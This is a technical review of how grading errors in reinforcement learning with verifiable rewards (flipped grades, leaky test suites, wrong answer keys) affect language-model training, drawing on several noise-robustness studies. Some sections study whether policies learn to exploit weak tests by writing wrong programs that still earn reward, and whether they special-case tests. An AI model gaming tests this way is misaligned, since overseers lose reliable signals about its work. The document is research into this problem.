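The idea that unrelated errors cancel is older than RLVR. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained supervised image classifiers on a fixed set of correctly labeled images plus images with random labels. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, a network still classified more than 90% of test images correctly with 100 random labels for every correct one. On CIFAR-10, which contains small photographs of ten kinds of objects, accuracy was 85% with ten random labels for every correct one. The researchers proposed that this happens because the gradients from random labels in a batch "roughly cancel out", while those from correct labels add up. Consistent with this, larger batches made training more robust.

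Rolnick and colleagues also made the errors less random. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, they favored particular false labels for each digit, and performance hardly changed until the most common false label was nearly as frequent as the true one. This matches the distinction between unrelated and common signs, because an error matters when it recurs almost as often as the correct answer. However, their method added wrong labels without removing any right ones, whereas a misprint in an answer key replaces a good problem with a bad one. They found that losing correct examples does more damage than gaining incorrect ones. To reach 90% accuracy on MNIST, the model needed 2,000 clean labels when there were ten noisy labels per clean one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

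Chatterjee (2020), in *Coherent Gradients*, proposed this cancellation as part of a general explanation for why neural networks learn patterns that carry over to new data. Similar examples have similar gradients. When two examples' gradients share a component, that component counts twice in the sum, so the network changes fastest in directions that help many examples. For m gradients of equal length, the sum is about √m times as long as one gradient if they are unrelated and m times as long if they are identical, which is the same difference as between 0.00014 and 0.002.

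Chatterjee tested this by shuffling the labels of 25% to 100% of the MNIST training images. The network eventually fitted every label, but it learned the images with unchanged labels faster. In a second experiment, Chatterjee capped the most extreme gradients for each parameter in a batch of 100. When the two highest and two lowest values were capped, training accuracy never exceeded the share of labels that were still correct. The network apparently could no longer memorize the wrong labels, as the hypothesis predicts for gradient directions that only a few examples support.

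Later work supported parts of this and complicated others. In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) proved that when label errors are spread evenly over the classes, certain classifiers approach the best possible accuracy, given enough data, as long as the probability of a random label stays below (K − 1)/K for K classes, or 90% for ten classes. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) gives a small example in which training on the median gradient, which ignores directions that only one training example supports, removes the gap between training and test performance even for random labels. But *Towards understanding deep learning with the natural clustering prior* (2022) quotes a follow-up by Chatterjee and Zielinski, who concluded from more extensive measurements that the connection between aligned gradients and generalization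 "is complicated". One complication is that a few difficult examples can dominate the gradient once the network classifies the ordinary ones correctly.

### Help from correctly graded problems

Yang and colleagues proved a related result for the misgraded problems themselves in RLVR. They studied problems where the answer key is wrong and the policy can produce the keyed answer, and tracked the ratio between the probability of the right answer and that of the keyed one. Their central condition, cross-sample coupling, compares the gradient of the right answer to a correctly graded problem with that of the right answer to a misgraded one. The dot product of the two gradients must average at least some positive number γ. The larger γ is, the more practice on correctly graded problems helps with the misgraded ones.

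The theorem gives the average drift of the log-ratio per step, apart from the learning rate, as

    drift = γ(1 − ρ)G_c − ρG_n

where ρ is the share of problems with wrong keys, and G_c and G_n are the average sizes of the advantages on correctly graded and misgraded problems. The right answer gains ground early in training if ρ is below γG_c / (γG_c + G_n). With equal advantages, this threshold is 50% for γ = 1 but only 9% for γ = 0.1. Above the threshold, the theorem predicts that the wrong answers win. It also requires that the right answer start out more likely than the wrong one, that the learning rate be small, and that each problem get enough rollouts.

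*TraPO* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for pairs of similar questions. If their gradients align, a GRPO update on one question makes right answers to the other more likely and wrong answers less likely. Neither result shows how often gradients align. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) cautions that one update direction can work well for some prompts and poorly for others.

Yang and colleagues checked their theorem on 800 math problems, half of which had wrong answer keys. Early in training, the policy's most common answer became correct more often on both halves, and the misgraded half fell behind only later. Coupling would produce this pattern, but they tracked answers, not dot products, so the result doesn't establish the size of γ.

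The formula also makes two simplifications that matter for isolated errors. Its second term grows with the share of wrong keys, as if every wrong key pushed toward the wrong answer on every misgraded problem, which looks too pessimistic for errors with unrelated causes. But the coupling condition leaves out any effect by which correctly graded problems make the wrong answer more likely, and practice on them may reinforce the forgotten-borrow solution along with the right one.

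### Where the argument is weakest

Errors cancel across problems, not over time. A persistent error pushes the same way in every epoch, so its effect never averages out on its own problem. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* contrasts such errors with the random flips in many robustness experiments, which are redrawn each epoch. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows in a related model that if errors depend only on whether a response is correct, they merely shrink every covariance with the true reward by the factor J. This is not guaranteed for persistent errors.

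Repetition also affects the sum over all problems. In the example with 200 mistakes, suppose the policy samples eight rollouts per problem and succeeds on half of the rollouts for correctly graded problems. Chance coincidences between rounding and success on those problems then add a random push of about 0.0007 per epoch, five times the typical push from the unrelated mistakes. The coincidences change each epoch while the mistakes repeat, so by this estimate the total push from the mistakes would match the sampling noise after about 25 epochs. It would still be far smaller than the penalty on a harmful habit.

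The assumption of random signs is also weak. A false positive always rewards a wrong response, so any habit that makes wrong answers more likely, such as guessing or skipping a check, tends to covary positively with false positives on many problems at once. Correct grades penalize these same habits. If guessing gains as much on each misgraded problem as it loses on each correctly graded one, misgrading 2% of problems reduces the pressure against guessing to 96% of normal. The policy still learns not to guess, but a little more slowly. The pressure would reverse only if more than half of the problems rewarded guessing.

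Signs can also agree because the mistakes come from one source. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that the errors of nine leading language-model judges are so strongly correlated that the nine are equivalent to about two independent votes. If one judge grades a whole training set, its mistakes on different problems may well favor the same style of response. The survey also reports that failures of rule-based checkers are correlated among the rollouts for a single problem. That correlation matters less for learned behavior, because a group has no effect when the checker rejects all eight of its rollouts.

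The restraint from correctly graded problems can also weaken. Once the policy solves a problem in every rollout, that problem stops contributing to the gradient. Misgraded problems, where rewards still vary, then make up more of what remains. Chatterjee saw a similar reversal on MNIST with 25% and 50% of the labels shuffled. The correctly labeled images contributed most of the progress at first, and the mislabeled ones contributed most after the network had fitted the correct ones. In RLVR, the restraint should return if a bad habit starts to cause wrong answers on the correctly graded problems, because their rewards would vary again, but not if the habit leaves those answers correct.

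The hardest assumption to check is that the mistakes are unrelated in the way the policy represents them. In Chatterjee's account, the network's current parameters determine which examples count as similar, so similarity changes during training. At the start, it is mostly superficial. For example, two images that differ in the brightness of a few pixels count as close, while an image and a shifted copy of it may not. A language model starts RLVR with far richer similarities learned in earlier training, and these may not match the categories a person would use to sort an error log. Two hundred wrong answer keys might look like scattered misprints but come disproportionately from one textbook, whose phrasing the policy can recognize.

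## Training runs with errors scattered at random

The easiest way to study grading mistakes is to take a reliable verifier and flip some of its grades at random. Most policies keep learning even when the flips are frequent, but the reported loss of accuracy ranges from almost nothing to 30 percentage points.

### How much signal is left

Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of wrong responses and rejects 20% of correct ones, and nothing else about a response affects the chance of an error. A correct response then earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The gap between them is 0.7, where a perfect verifier would give a gap of 1. In general, with false-positive rate f₊ and false-negative rate f₋,

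    average reward = f₊ + J × true reward,   where J = 1 − f₊ − f₋

J is the Youden index, the rate at which the verifier accepts correct responses minus the rate at which it accepts wrong ones. The term f₊ is the same for every response, so it cancels when the algorithm subtracts the group's mean, leaving only J times the true signal. The covariance between any habit and the reward shrinks by the same factor, so errors of this kind cannot, on average, reinforce a habit that correct grades would discourage.

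GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which the errors change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati et al., 2026) shows that the errors multiply the expected gradient on a problem by J times the ratio of the clean standard deviation to the noisy one. In the example with J = 0.7, this leaves 70% of the signal on a problem that the policy solves half the time, but only 45% on one it solves 5% of the time and 36% on one it solves 95% of the time. On problems this hard or this easy, most of the variation in the rewards comes from the errors.

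### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues turned this into a prediction about whole training runs. In the simplest version of their model, the policy gives either a right or a wrong response to a problem, and w is the probability of a wrong one. Under GRPO it changes as

    dw/dt = −η × (J / σ) × [w(1 − w)]²

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. Everything apart from J is positive, so the sign of J sets the direction. If J is positive, wrong responses die out. If it is zero, the policy only drifts at random, and if it is negative, wrong responses take over. Rad and colleagues sum this up as "rate, not fate", since any positive J leads to the same endpoint. At J = 0.5, getting there takes roughly twice as many steps.

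A January 2026 experiment tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B for two epochs on 10,239 Python problems, with grades flipped independently for each rollout. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
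| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

The direction of change agrees with the model in every row. At J = 0.7, the policy made 73% of the gain it made with correct grades, about what slower learning would produce. But two epochs are too few to show whether the noisy runs would eventually have caught up, and Rad and colleagues do not settle that question.

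The collapse in the last row is much larger than the formula suggests. For a problem with a 12.8% success rate, training at J = −0.1 initially pushes the model toward wrong responses only about a fifteenth as strongly as training with a correct verifier pushes it toward right ones. Rad and colleagues suspect that responses became too long as performance fell. Their software gives truncated responses zero reward, which adds false negatives and lowers J further.

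### Flipping groups, tests and single rollouts

Plesner and colleagues (April 2026) tested whether the arrangement of the flips matters. They trained Qwen3 8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems with three tests each, and rewarded each program with the share of tests it passed. They flipped results in four ways: single test results, all the results of one rollout, one test's results for every rollout in the group, or every result in the group. Each time a problem came up again, they drew new flips.

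Most of the runs used whole-group flips. The table gives the true reward on 90 validation problems, averaged over two evaluations late in training. The untrained model scored 0.487.

| Groups flipped | J | Runs | True reward | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 4 | 0.890 | |
| 5% | 0.9 | 3 | 0.882 | −0.8 (−4.3 to +2.7) |
| 10% | 0.8 | 6 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−3.0 to +1.8) |
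| 15% | 0.7 | 4 | 0.885 | −0.5 (−2.7 to +1.7) |
| 20% | 0.6 | 4 | 0.884 | −0.6 (−2.9 to +1.8) |
| 25% | 0.5 | 4 | 0.876 | −1.4 (−3.5 to +0.8) |
| 30% | 0.4 | 4 | 0.870 | −2.0 (−4.2 to +0.2) |
| 40% | 0.2 | 4 | 0.806 | −8.4 (−13.1 to −3.8) |
| 50% | 0 | 4 | 0.355 | −53.5 (−107.3 to +0.3) |

At error rates up to 20%, the average loss is below one point, although the intervals include losses of about three or four points. The intervals account for differences between training runs but not for the choice of validation problems. At 50%, the four runs differed so much that the interval includes impossible values.

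Some of this robustness may come from formatting. A response without a code block received a penalty of −0.25, which Plesner and colleagues never flipped. Early responses often ran out of space before they reached an answer, so part of the improvement may come from learning to finish, which the noise did not affect.

Whole-group flips do so little damage because inverting every grade turns each advantage A into −A, so a flipped group only cancels the update from a normal one. If this happens with probability p, the expected advantage is (1 − p)A + p(−A) = (1 − 2p)A. For the group with six right answers and two wrong ones, a flip rate of 10% reduces the average advantages from +0.58 and −1.73 to +0.46 and −1.39. The right answers keep a higher average advantage than the wrong ones until p reaches 50%. Plesner and colleagues caution that this scaling holds for unclipped gradients and for groups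 without format penalties. Once the policy has moved far enough for clipping to take effect, a flipped group's update is no longer the exact opposite of a normal one's.

Flips that hit rollouts separately did more harm at the same rate of 10%:

| What was flipped | Qwen3 8B, final true reward | GLM4 9B, final true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.884 | 0.884 |
| The whole group | 0.883 | 0.895 |
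| One test, for all rollouts | 0.881 | 0.869 |
| All tests, for one rollout | 0.863 | 0.835 |
| Single test results | 0.852 | 0.864 |

Apart from the first two rows, these figures come from only one or two runs each, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

A group of 16 correct programs suggests why flipping rewards separately is worse than flipping a whole group's rewards together. If all the rewards flip from 1 to 0, every advantage is still zero and the group has no effect on training. But if each rollout has its own 10% chance of a flip, at least one flip occurs in 81% of such groups. When exactly one occurs, the program with the flipped reward gets an advantage of −3.87 and the other fifteen get +0.26. The resulting updates have no consistent direction, but they make up more of the training as the policy masters more problems.

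In groups with both right and wrong programs, separate flips also increase the spread of the rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks the signal further. For a policy that succeeds on 90% of its attempts, the expected difference in advantage between right and wrong programs is about 22% smaller than with whole-group flips. Both effects follow from the formula, but nobody has measured how much of the extra loss they explain.

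Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that judged whether a program would pass. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true reward peaked at 0.871, compared with 0.900 for real tests. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, it peaked at 0.704 and then fell, while the judge's scores kept rising. Each judge was used in only one run. A judge's errors can depend on what a response contains, as when a verifier rewards a keyword, and J then no longer describes their effect.

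### Flipping whole problems in math

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reported a similar tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 math problems and, for a randomly chosen share of the problems, reversed the grades of all four rollouts. With correct grades, accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark rose from about 5% to a peak of 75.85%. It still reached 72.02% when grades were reversed on 40% of the problems, but training failed at 50%.

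This loss is surprisingly small for J = 0.2. Lv and colleagues suggest that wrong responses often contain useful reasoning that is worth rewarding. To test this, they ignored the answers and rewarded only phrases such as "First I need to" and "We know that". Accuracy peaked at 70.21% before the responses grew too long to finish.

That second experiment weakens the first as evidence of tolerance to noise. If the model can get within six points of its best score without information about correctness, a high score under flipped grades doesn't prove that it learned much from the remaining correct grades. Gupta and Joshi describe a related result for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from entirely random rewards and 29.1 from correct ones. Llama and OLMo models gained little or got worse. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the Qwen model had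 already seen the benchmark. It could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from the first 60% of their text.

Llama-3.1-8B did far worse under flipped grades. Gupta and Joshi report that it collapsed in Lv and colleagues' experiments when the grades on 30% of problems were flipped, even though J was still 0.4, where the theory predicts only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to the model's weak reasoning.

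The training algorithm may have contributed, though this explanation is untested. Lv and colleagues used PPO, a predecessor of GRPO that compares each reward with an estimate from a second model instead of with the group's rewards. When all four rollouts fail on a flipped problem, as often happens with a weak model, GRPO gives them zero advantage, whereas PPO can reinforce all four.

### Where the losses were larger

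El Mansouri and colleagues found that independent flips for each rollout did much more harm. They used Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that subtracts the group's mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and the harder MATH.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy with correct grades | Points lost at J = 0.7 | Points lost at J = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
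| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 4.9 | 12.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 5.9 | 15.5 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 9.2 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 12.8 | 27.4 |

At J = 0.1, the smaller Llama model lost 30.7 points. The larger one lost almost none at J = 0.3, so not all Llama models are fragile.

Gupta and Joshi point to three features of the training setup that may account for the size of these losses. First, the number of epochs was fixed, so a policy that learned more slowly ended up behind. Second, the runs had no clipping, and restoring it in a short test raised accuracy under noise by about six points. Third, the runs had a KL penalty, which changes the endpoint of training. The policy settles where the push from the rewards balances the pull toward the reference model, so a weaker push leaves it closer to the reference. El Mansouri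 and colleagues prove that the resulting accuracy is strictly lower than with correct grades, so "rate, not fate" applies only to training without a penalty.

How much the grading errors lower the final success rate depends on the strength of the penalty. For a problem that the reference model solves 20% of the time, with the error rates from the first example and a penalty multiplier of 1, the formula predicts that the policy settles at a success rate of about 50%, compared with 68% for correct grades. If the multiplier is 0.1, both rates are practically 100%. A weak penalty therefore can't explain a loss of 10 or 20 points by itself.

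El Mansouri and colleagues propose replacing each reward r with (r − f₊)/J, whose average equals the true reward. After the group's mean is subtracted, this multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which strengthens the rewards relative to the KL penalty. At J = 0.7, the correction raised Qwen3-0.6B from 69.4% to 71.2% and Llama-3.2-1B from 59.8% to 71.0%, five points higher than Llama reached with correct grades. They think the correction may act as regularization. But it only restores the average strength of the correct signal, so Llama's result may also mean that differences of a few points between these runs are partly chance.

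*Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (2026) tests whether extra computation can make up for a noisy verifier by training Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K with different numbers of rollouts per problem. The accuracy gap persisted, and each increase in rollouts helped less than the last. This is evidence against using more rollouts to compensate for bad grades, but it doesn't directly test "rate, not fate". In Rad and colleagues' model, larger groups reduce the random variation around the expected update but leave J unchanged. The average push toward right answers therefore stays as weak as before, and closing the gap would take more training steps.

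The two studies also differ on which errors are worse. At J = 0.3, Rad and colleagues got lower accuracy with false positives, while accuracy on GSM8K fell faster with false negatives. The difficulty of the problems may explain this. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, a 70% false-positive rate rewards so many wrong responses that, by Rad and colleagues' formula, the difference in advantage between right and wrong responses is less than half of what it would be with a 70% false-negative rate. At a success rate of 80%, false negatives leave the smaller difference. GSM8K is the easier task, so this is probably true of more of its problems.

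Plesner and colleagues also tried to compare the two kinds of error, but their design could not separate the effects. For each group of rollouts, they made one random draw to decide whether false positives would occur throughout the group and another to decide the same for false negatives. If only false positives occur, every rollout passes, and if only false negatives occur, every rollout fails. The advantages are zero in both cases, so swapping the two rates makes almost no difference to training.

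### Redrawn flips and persistent mistakes

All these studies measured accuracy on problems outside the training set. A harmful learned behavior would have lowered that accuracy, though a harmless habit could have spread without affecting it. Accuracy fell only slightly in Plesner and colleagues' runs with up to 20% of groups flipped, which suggests that scattered mistakes taught the policy little that hurt it on other problems. These random flips are the easiest case because they depended only on whether a response was correct, whereas a wrong answer key can reward a reusable mistake, such as forgetting to borrow in subtraction.

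Random flips give even less evidence about memorized responses, because they change each time a problem is repeated. If a training run reverses a new random 20% of groups in each epoch, each problem has J = 0.6, and repetition favors the right answer on every problem. If the run reverses the same 20% of problems every time, the average J is still 0.6, but it is 1 on most problems and −1 on the rest. The two runs look the same during the first epoch. After that, the second keeps pushing the policy toward wrong responses on a fifth of the problems.

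Lv and colleagues' results cover 150 steps of 128 problems each, in total about a third of their training set, so few if any problems came up twice. Plesner and colleagues had only 374 training problems and used 48 per step, so each problem came up about 33 times. With 20% of groups flipped, a typical problem received reversed grades about seven times and correct grades about 26 times.

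## Training runs with errors fixed to particular problems

Some grading errors recur every time a problem is graded, as when a weak test suite accepts the same wrong program or an answer key contains a misprint. In 2026, several groups trained models with such errors and compared them with models trained on better tests or corrected keys. The reported drops in performance on new problems range from almost nothing to more than 25 percentage points.

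### The same tasks with weak and strong tests

In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Chuyifei Zhang trained pairs of models that differed only in the tests that decided the reward. The tasks came from MBPP, the collection of short Python problems that Plesner and colleagues also used. In one arm, a program earned the reward by passing the original tests, about three per task. In the other, it had to pass the automatically generated tests that MBPP+ adds, about 105 per task. Both arms used the same 250 tasks, random seeds and GRPO settings, with eight rollouts per group and no KL penalty.

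The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct for 400 steps per run, with five runs per arm. Chuyifei Zhang then repeated it with deepseek-coder-1.3b-instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The main comparisons were preregistered, with hypotheses and success criteria recorded before the data existed.

The Qwen models earned the reward on about 59% of rollouts with the weak tests and 50% with the strong tests, an exact difference of 8.37 points. This advantage did not appear on 292 new tasks, which were always scored with the extra tests. On those tasks, the models trained on strong tests finished 0.20 points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. The upper bound on the loss was 0.75 points, which met the preregistered criterion of ruling out a loss of 1.5 points. Five other ways of calculating the bound gave between 0.70 and 1.07 points. The other two model families also met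 the criterion.

These bounds look less tight when compared with the improvement from training. Training raised the pass rate on new tasks by only about two points in either arm, so a loss of 0.75 points would be more than a third of what the policy could have gained. The original tests accepted roughly 18% of the programs that failed the extra tests and rejected about 1% of those that passed them, which gives a J of about 0.8. Random errors with that J would slow learning by about a fifth and reduce the gain by around 0.4 points. That loss is well within the interval, so although the experiment rules out serious damage, it can't rule out a slowdown of this size.

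The number of times each task came up can be calculated from the other figures. In the weak-test arm, 2,821 programs passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. These made up 8.82% of rollouts, so there were about 32,000 rollouts in all. Across five runs of 400 steps, that is 16 rollouts per step, or two tasks with eight rollouts each. A run therefore visited each of the 250 tasks 400 × 2 / 250 = 3.2 times on average and sampled about 26 programs for it.

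### What the weak tests rewarded

A program that passes the original tests and fails the extra ones is suspect, but it may still be correct, because the extra tests contain errors too. One task asks for the longest run of capital letters in a string. The reference solution that generated the expected answers overwrites the longest run with the latest one, so for "Aaa" it returns 0 instead of 1. As a result, 48 of the task's 102 extra tests have wrong expected answers, and no fully correct program can pass them. Another task specifies whole numbers as input, but three of its tests supply decimals, which crash many correct solutions.

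Chuyifei Zhang therefore checked all 2,821 suspect passes against written rules and found that 47.57% were truly wrong programs. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because many suspect passes come from the same few tasks. An earlier version of the rules put the share at 68.84%, but it fell as the audit found more defective tests. These defects are concentrated in a few tasks that produced many suspect passes, so the average share of truly wrong programs rises to 81% when every task counts equally.

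About 4% of all rollouts, or 7% of the rewarded ones, were wrong programs that earned the reward. On some tasks, the strong-test arm withheld the reward from correct programs. The experiment compares two faulty verifiers, so it may understate how much a flawless one would help.

The weak tests did push the policy toward suspect programs. In 11.9% of the groups where at least one program passed the original tests, every program that passed was suspect, so all the positive advantage went to suspect programs. On tasks where all passing programs from the untrained model had been suspect, 77% of groups contained both passes and failures and so produced a gradient. Only 15% of these groups included a program that passed both sets of tests.

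### Selection or learning

Wrong programs could have received so much reward for two reasons. The model may have written them all along and the tests accepted them, which Chuyifei Zhang calls selection. Or the model may have learned to write more of them because they were rewarded. The evidence favors selection, although some of it is weaker than it first appears.

If the models were learning to write suspect programs, those programs should make up a growing share of rewarded rollouts. In the Qwen runs, the share was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the uncertainty. The share was also flat for Llama and fell slightly for DeepSeek. A second preregistered experiment trained fresh DeepSeek and Llama models for 800 steps, so each task came up about 6.4 times. The share of groups in which only suspect programs passed did not grow in either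 family, while the rate of good programs rose.

For DeepSeek, this test could reliably detect growth of 0.43 points per 100 steps, or about 3.4 points over the whole run. The Llama test was much less sensitive and would have missed a total rise of four points about 63% of the time. The share of suspect programs among passing programs can also stay steady while their number grows, because a policy that gets better at passing the original tests can write more good programs and more suspect ones in the same proportion. By one estimate, the rate of suspect programs among all of Llama's rollouts rose, mostly early in training, but a second estimate was compatible with no change.

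Chuyifei Zhang also sampled new programs from the three untrained models on the 11 tasks that most consistently produced suspect passes. Most of these tasks had a characteristic wrong output. Among programs that passed the original tests but failed the extra ones, this output was at least as common for the untrained models as for the trained models on 9 of the 11 tasks. Other ways of combining the models gave 7 or 10 tasks.

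This shows the mistakes existed before training, but it is a poor test of whether training made them more frequent. If a weak test suite lets through only one kind of wrong program, that kind will make up 100% of the suspect passes both before and after training, however often the policy writes it. On one task about removing names from a list, the characteristic output's share of suspect passes did rise, from 50% for the untrained models to 94.5% for the trained ones.

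On the task with the most persistent leak, all 55 truly wrong programs were different, so the policy had evidently not memorized one exact program. The programs could still share a bug, since they might differ only in their variable names. A search for known signs of cheating, such as special cases for particular tests, found none.

In the DeepSeek and Llama runs, Chuyifei Zhang checked more directly whether training had raised the probability of suspect programs more than that of good programs of similar length. Zhang found no such effect to within 0.001 to 0.0024 nats per token, or at most about a quarter of a percent of each token's probability. But over a 100-token program, a difference of 0.0024 nats per token would add up to a 27% change in probability, so the check could have missed small amounts of memorization.

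Results on new tasks are more informative about learned behavior. A policy that had learned from weak tests to ignore empty lists or repeated values should do worse on new tasks whose original tests overlook such cases. The Qwen models showed this pattern. On 47 new MBPP tasks with leaky original tests, the weak-test arm finished 1.60 points behind, while on the other 81 the arms were level. But five tasks accounted for 60% of that gap, and Chuyifei Zhang chose this comparison after seeing the data. For DeepSeek, the difference went the other way, and for Llama it was too uncertain to interpret. These results don't establish a learned habit, though an average over all new tasks could easily hide a small one.

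### Finding the leaks before training

If weak tests mostly reward mistakes the model already makes, sampling the untrained model should show where the false positives will occur. Chuyifei Zhang drew 16 programs per task from each untrained model and ran the original and extra tests on them. A task's leakiness is the share of programs passing the original tests that fail the extra ones. If 12 of the 16 programs pass the original tests and 9 of those fail the extra ones, the leakiness is 9/12 = 0.75.

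Leakiness predicted quite well which tasks would later reward suspect programs. Among the Qwen models, the rank correlation between leakiness and the suspect share of rewarded rollouts during training was 0.80, where 1 would mean that the two measures put the tasks in the same order. Controlling for difficulty barely changed the correlation. On the 77 training tasks with some leakiness, 45.9% of rewarded rollouts were suspect, compared with 2.1% on the other 173.

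| Starting model | Rank correlation between leakiness and suspect share | Gap in suspect share, leaky tasks against others | Suspect passes that were truly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 0.80 | 43.8 points | 47.6% |
| deepseek-coder-1.3b | 0.81 | 45.6 points | 45.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.70 | 34.4 points | 62.8% |

The last figure for Llama received the least checking and includes some programs that are not valid Python at all.

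The correlation is further evidence for selection. If the policy had discovered new ways to pass weak tests, the suspect passes should have spread to tasks where the untrained model rarely produced them, lowering the correlation. Instead, the correlation barely changed, from 0.77 early in training to 0.76 late.

A developer could use such an audit to decide which tests to repair. Half of the suspect passes in the Qwen runs came from 18 of the 250 tasks, although for some of these the extra tests were the ones that needed repair. The audit can also miss leaks on hard tasks. If only one of the 16 programs passes the original tests and it happens to be good, the measured leakiness is zero, based on that one program. During training, suspect programs appeared on 74 tasks that had looked clean in the audit, though they added little to the total. Leakiness also predicts where wrong programs will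 earn rewards, but not how much harm those rewards will do.

These results are for models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on problems that take a few lines of Python to solve. The 800-step runs used the same 250 tasks, so they extend the training time but not the range of problems.

### A larger cost on long coding tasks

*Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison on realistic software tasks and found that stronger tests did help. An AI agent first wrote wrong but plausible patches, using only the description of each issue. On 5,351 of 17,861 tasks, such a patch earned the full reward. The team then strengthened the tests where it could and trained Qwen3.5-4B on 4,889 of these tasks, once with the original tests and once with the stronger ones.

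The model initially solved about 47% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of software tasks. After 200 steps with the stronger tests, it solved 59.1%, while the run with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps. Most comparisons in *Arctic-SWE* use a single run per condition, so the exact difference is uncertain, but the run with the stronger tests was ahead at every point where Liu and colleagues compared the two.

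This result is easier to reconcile with the MBPP experiment when both losses are measured as a share of the gain the model could have made. The software model gained about 8 points with the original tests instead of 12, or roughly 30% less. The interval in the MBPP experiment allows for a similar relative loss, but the total gain there was so small that such a loss would be well under a point.

There are also reasons to expect more harm in the software tasks. Every task in that comparison had weak tests, compared with about a third of the MBPP tasks. Liu and colleagues also permanently retired a task once all eight of its rollouts had passed. By step 250, the run with the original tests had retired 40.9% of its tasks, against 29.0% for the run with the stronger tests. Some of those tasks could still have produced a gradient, because a stricter verifier would have rejected some of the eight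 patches. Losing those gradients slows learning even if the policy never learns a bad behavior.

The software model improved considerably with weak tests, which is evidence against its having learned a harmful behavior strong enough to cancel normal learning. Liu and colleagues did not report whether it made particular mistakes more often, so it may still have learned a behavior with a smaller effect.

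### Answer keys that are always wrong

Zhu and Kang studied a harsher case, in which the answer key could be wrong for every problem. Earlier researchers had reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from wrong answers as from right ones, but about a sixth of those supposedly wrong answers were correct. Zhu and Kang removed them using GPT-5 Pro and GPT-5, then checked 100 of the remaining keys by hand and found no correct ones. This left 12,769 problems whose keys were the model's own mistakes.

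Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained with GRPO for three epochs, using 16 rollouts per problem, and tested on other competition problems. Replacing 10% of the correct answer keys with wrong ones lowered average accuracy by 1.5 points compared with clean training. The drop grew steadily with the share of wrong keys and reached 9.8 points when all were wrong.

Several methods for coping with noisy rewards did not help. With half of the answer keys wrong, Zhu and Kang tried five variants of GRPO, including DAPO and a correction based on the true error rate, and all finished 3.1 to 7.3 points below clean training. The correction assumes that errors depend only on whether a response is correct, but a wrong answer key accepts one particular wrong answer and rejects everything else.

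A model trained with grading errors can score lower than a cleanly trained one because it learned something harmful or because it missed out on correct rewards. One useful comparison for telling these apart is a model rewarded only for putting its final answer in a box, which teaches the format but nothing about correctness. The model trained entirely on its own wrong answers scored about the same as this one or up to 5.6 points lower, depending on the benchmark. Most of the difference from clean training is therefore what one would expect from losing the correct rewards.

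With one attempt per problem, the model trained on wrong keys still did slightly better on average than it had before training, but with several attempts, its chance of getting at least one right was up to 6.1 points lower. Training on wrong keys had narrowed the range of new problems the model could solve. This is a learned behavior in the broad sense, because the change carried over to other problems, but it doesn't show that the model repeated the particular mistakes in the keys.

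Responses on the test problems were also 5% to 24% shorter than after clean training. Zhu and Kang take this as a sign that wrong answer keys weaken reasoning. But clean training may instead have taught the other model to write longer solutions, and comparing the two trained models doesn't show which one changed.

### Mistakes the model already makes

Zhu and Kang attribute their results to what they call a confirmation bias loop. The model earned more reward from its own wrong answers than from correct keys. It also became more confident, with its entropy (a measure of how varied its responses are) averaging 9% lower than in clean training. They conclude that training entrenched the model's existing errors instead of leading it to explore better solutions.

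The reward and entropy figures show that the policy fitted the wrong keys easily, but not whether the wrong answers came from shared faulty methods that would carry over from one problem to another. If a model often fails to borrow when subtracting, a key made from its mistakes rewards that error on many subtraction problems. But if it gets a different detail wrong in each problem, the rewarded errors have little in common. Zhu and Kang did not sort the keys by type of mistake or look for those mistakes in the test responses.

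Gupta and Joshi group these keys with the weak MBPP tests, as systematic errors that the policy cannot turn into a reward. That description fits new problems, where there is no key to match, but it fits the training problems less well, because on them the policy earned far more reward from the wrong keys than from correct ones.

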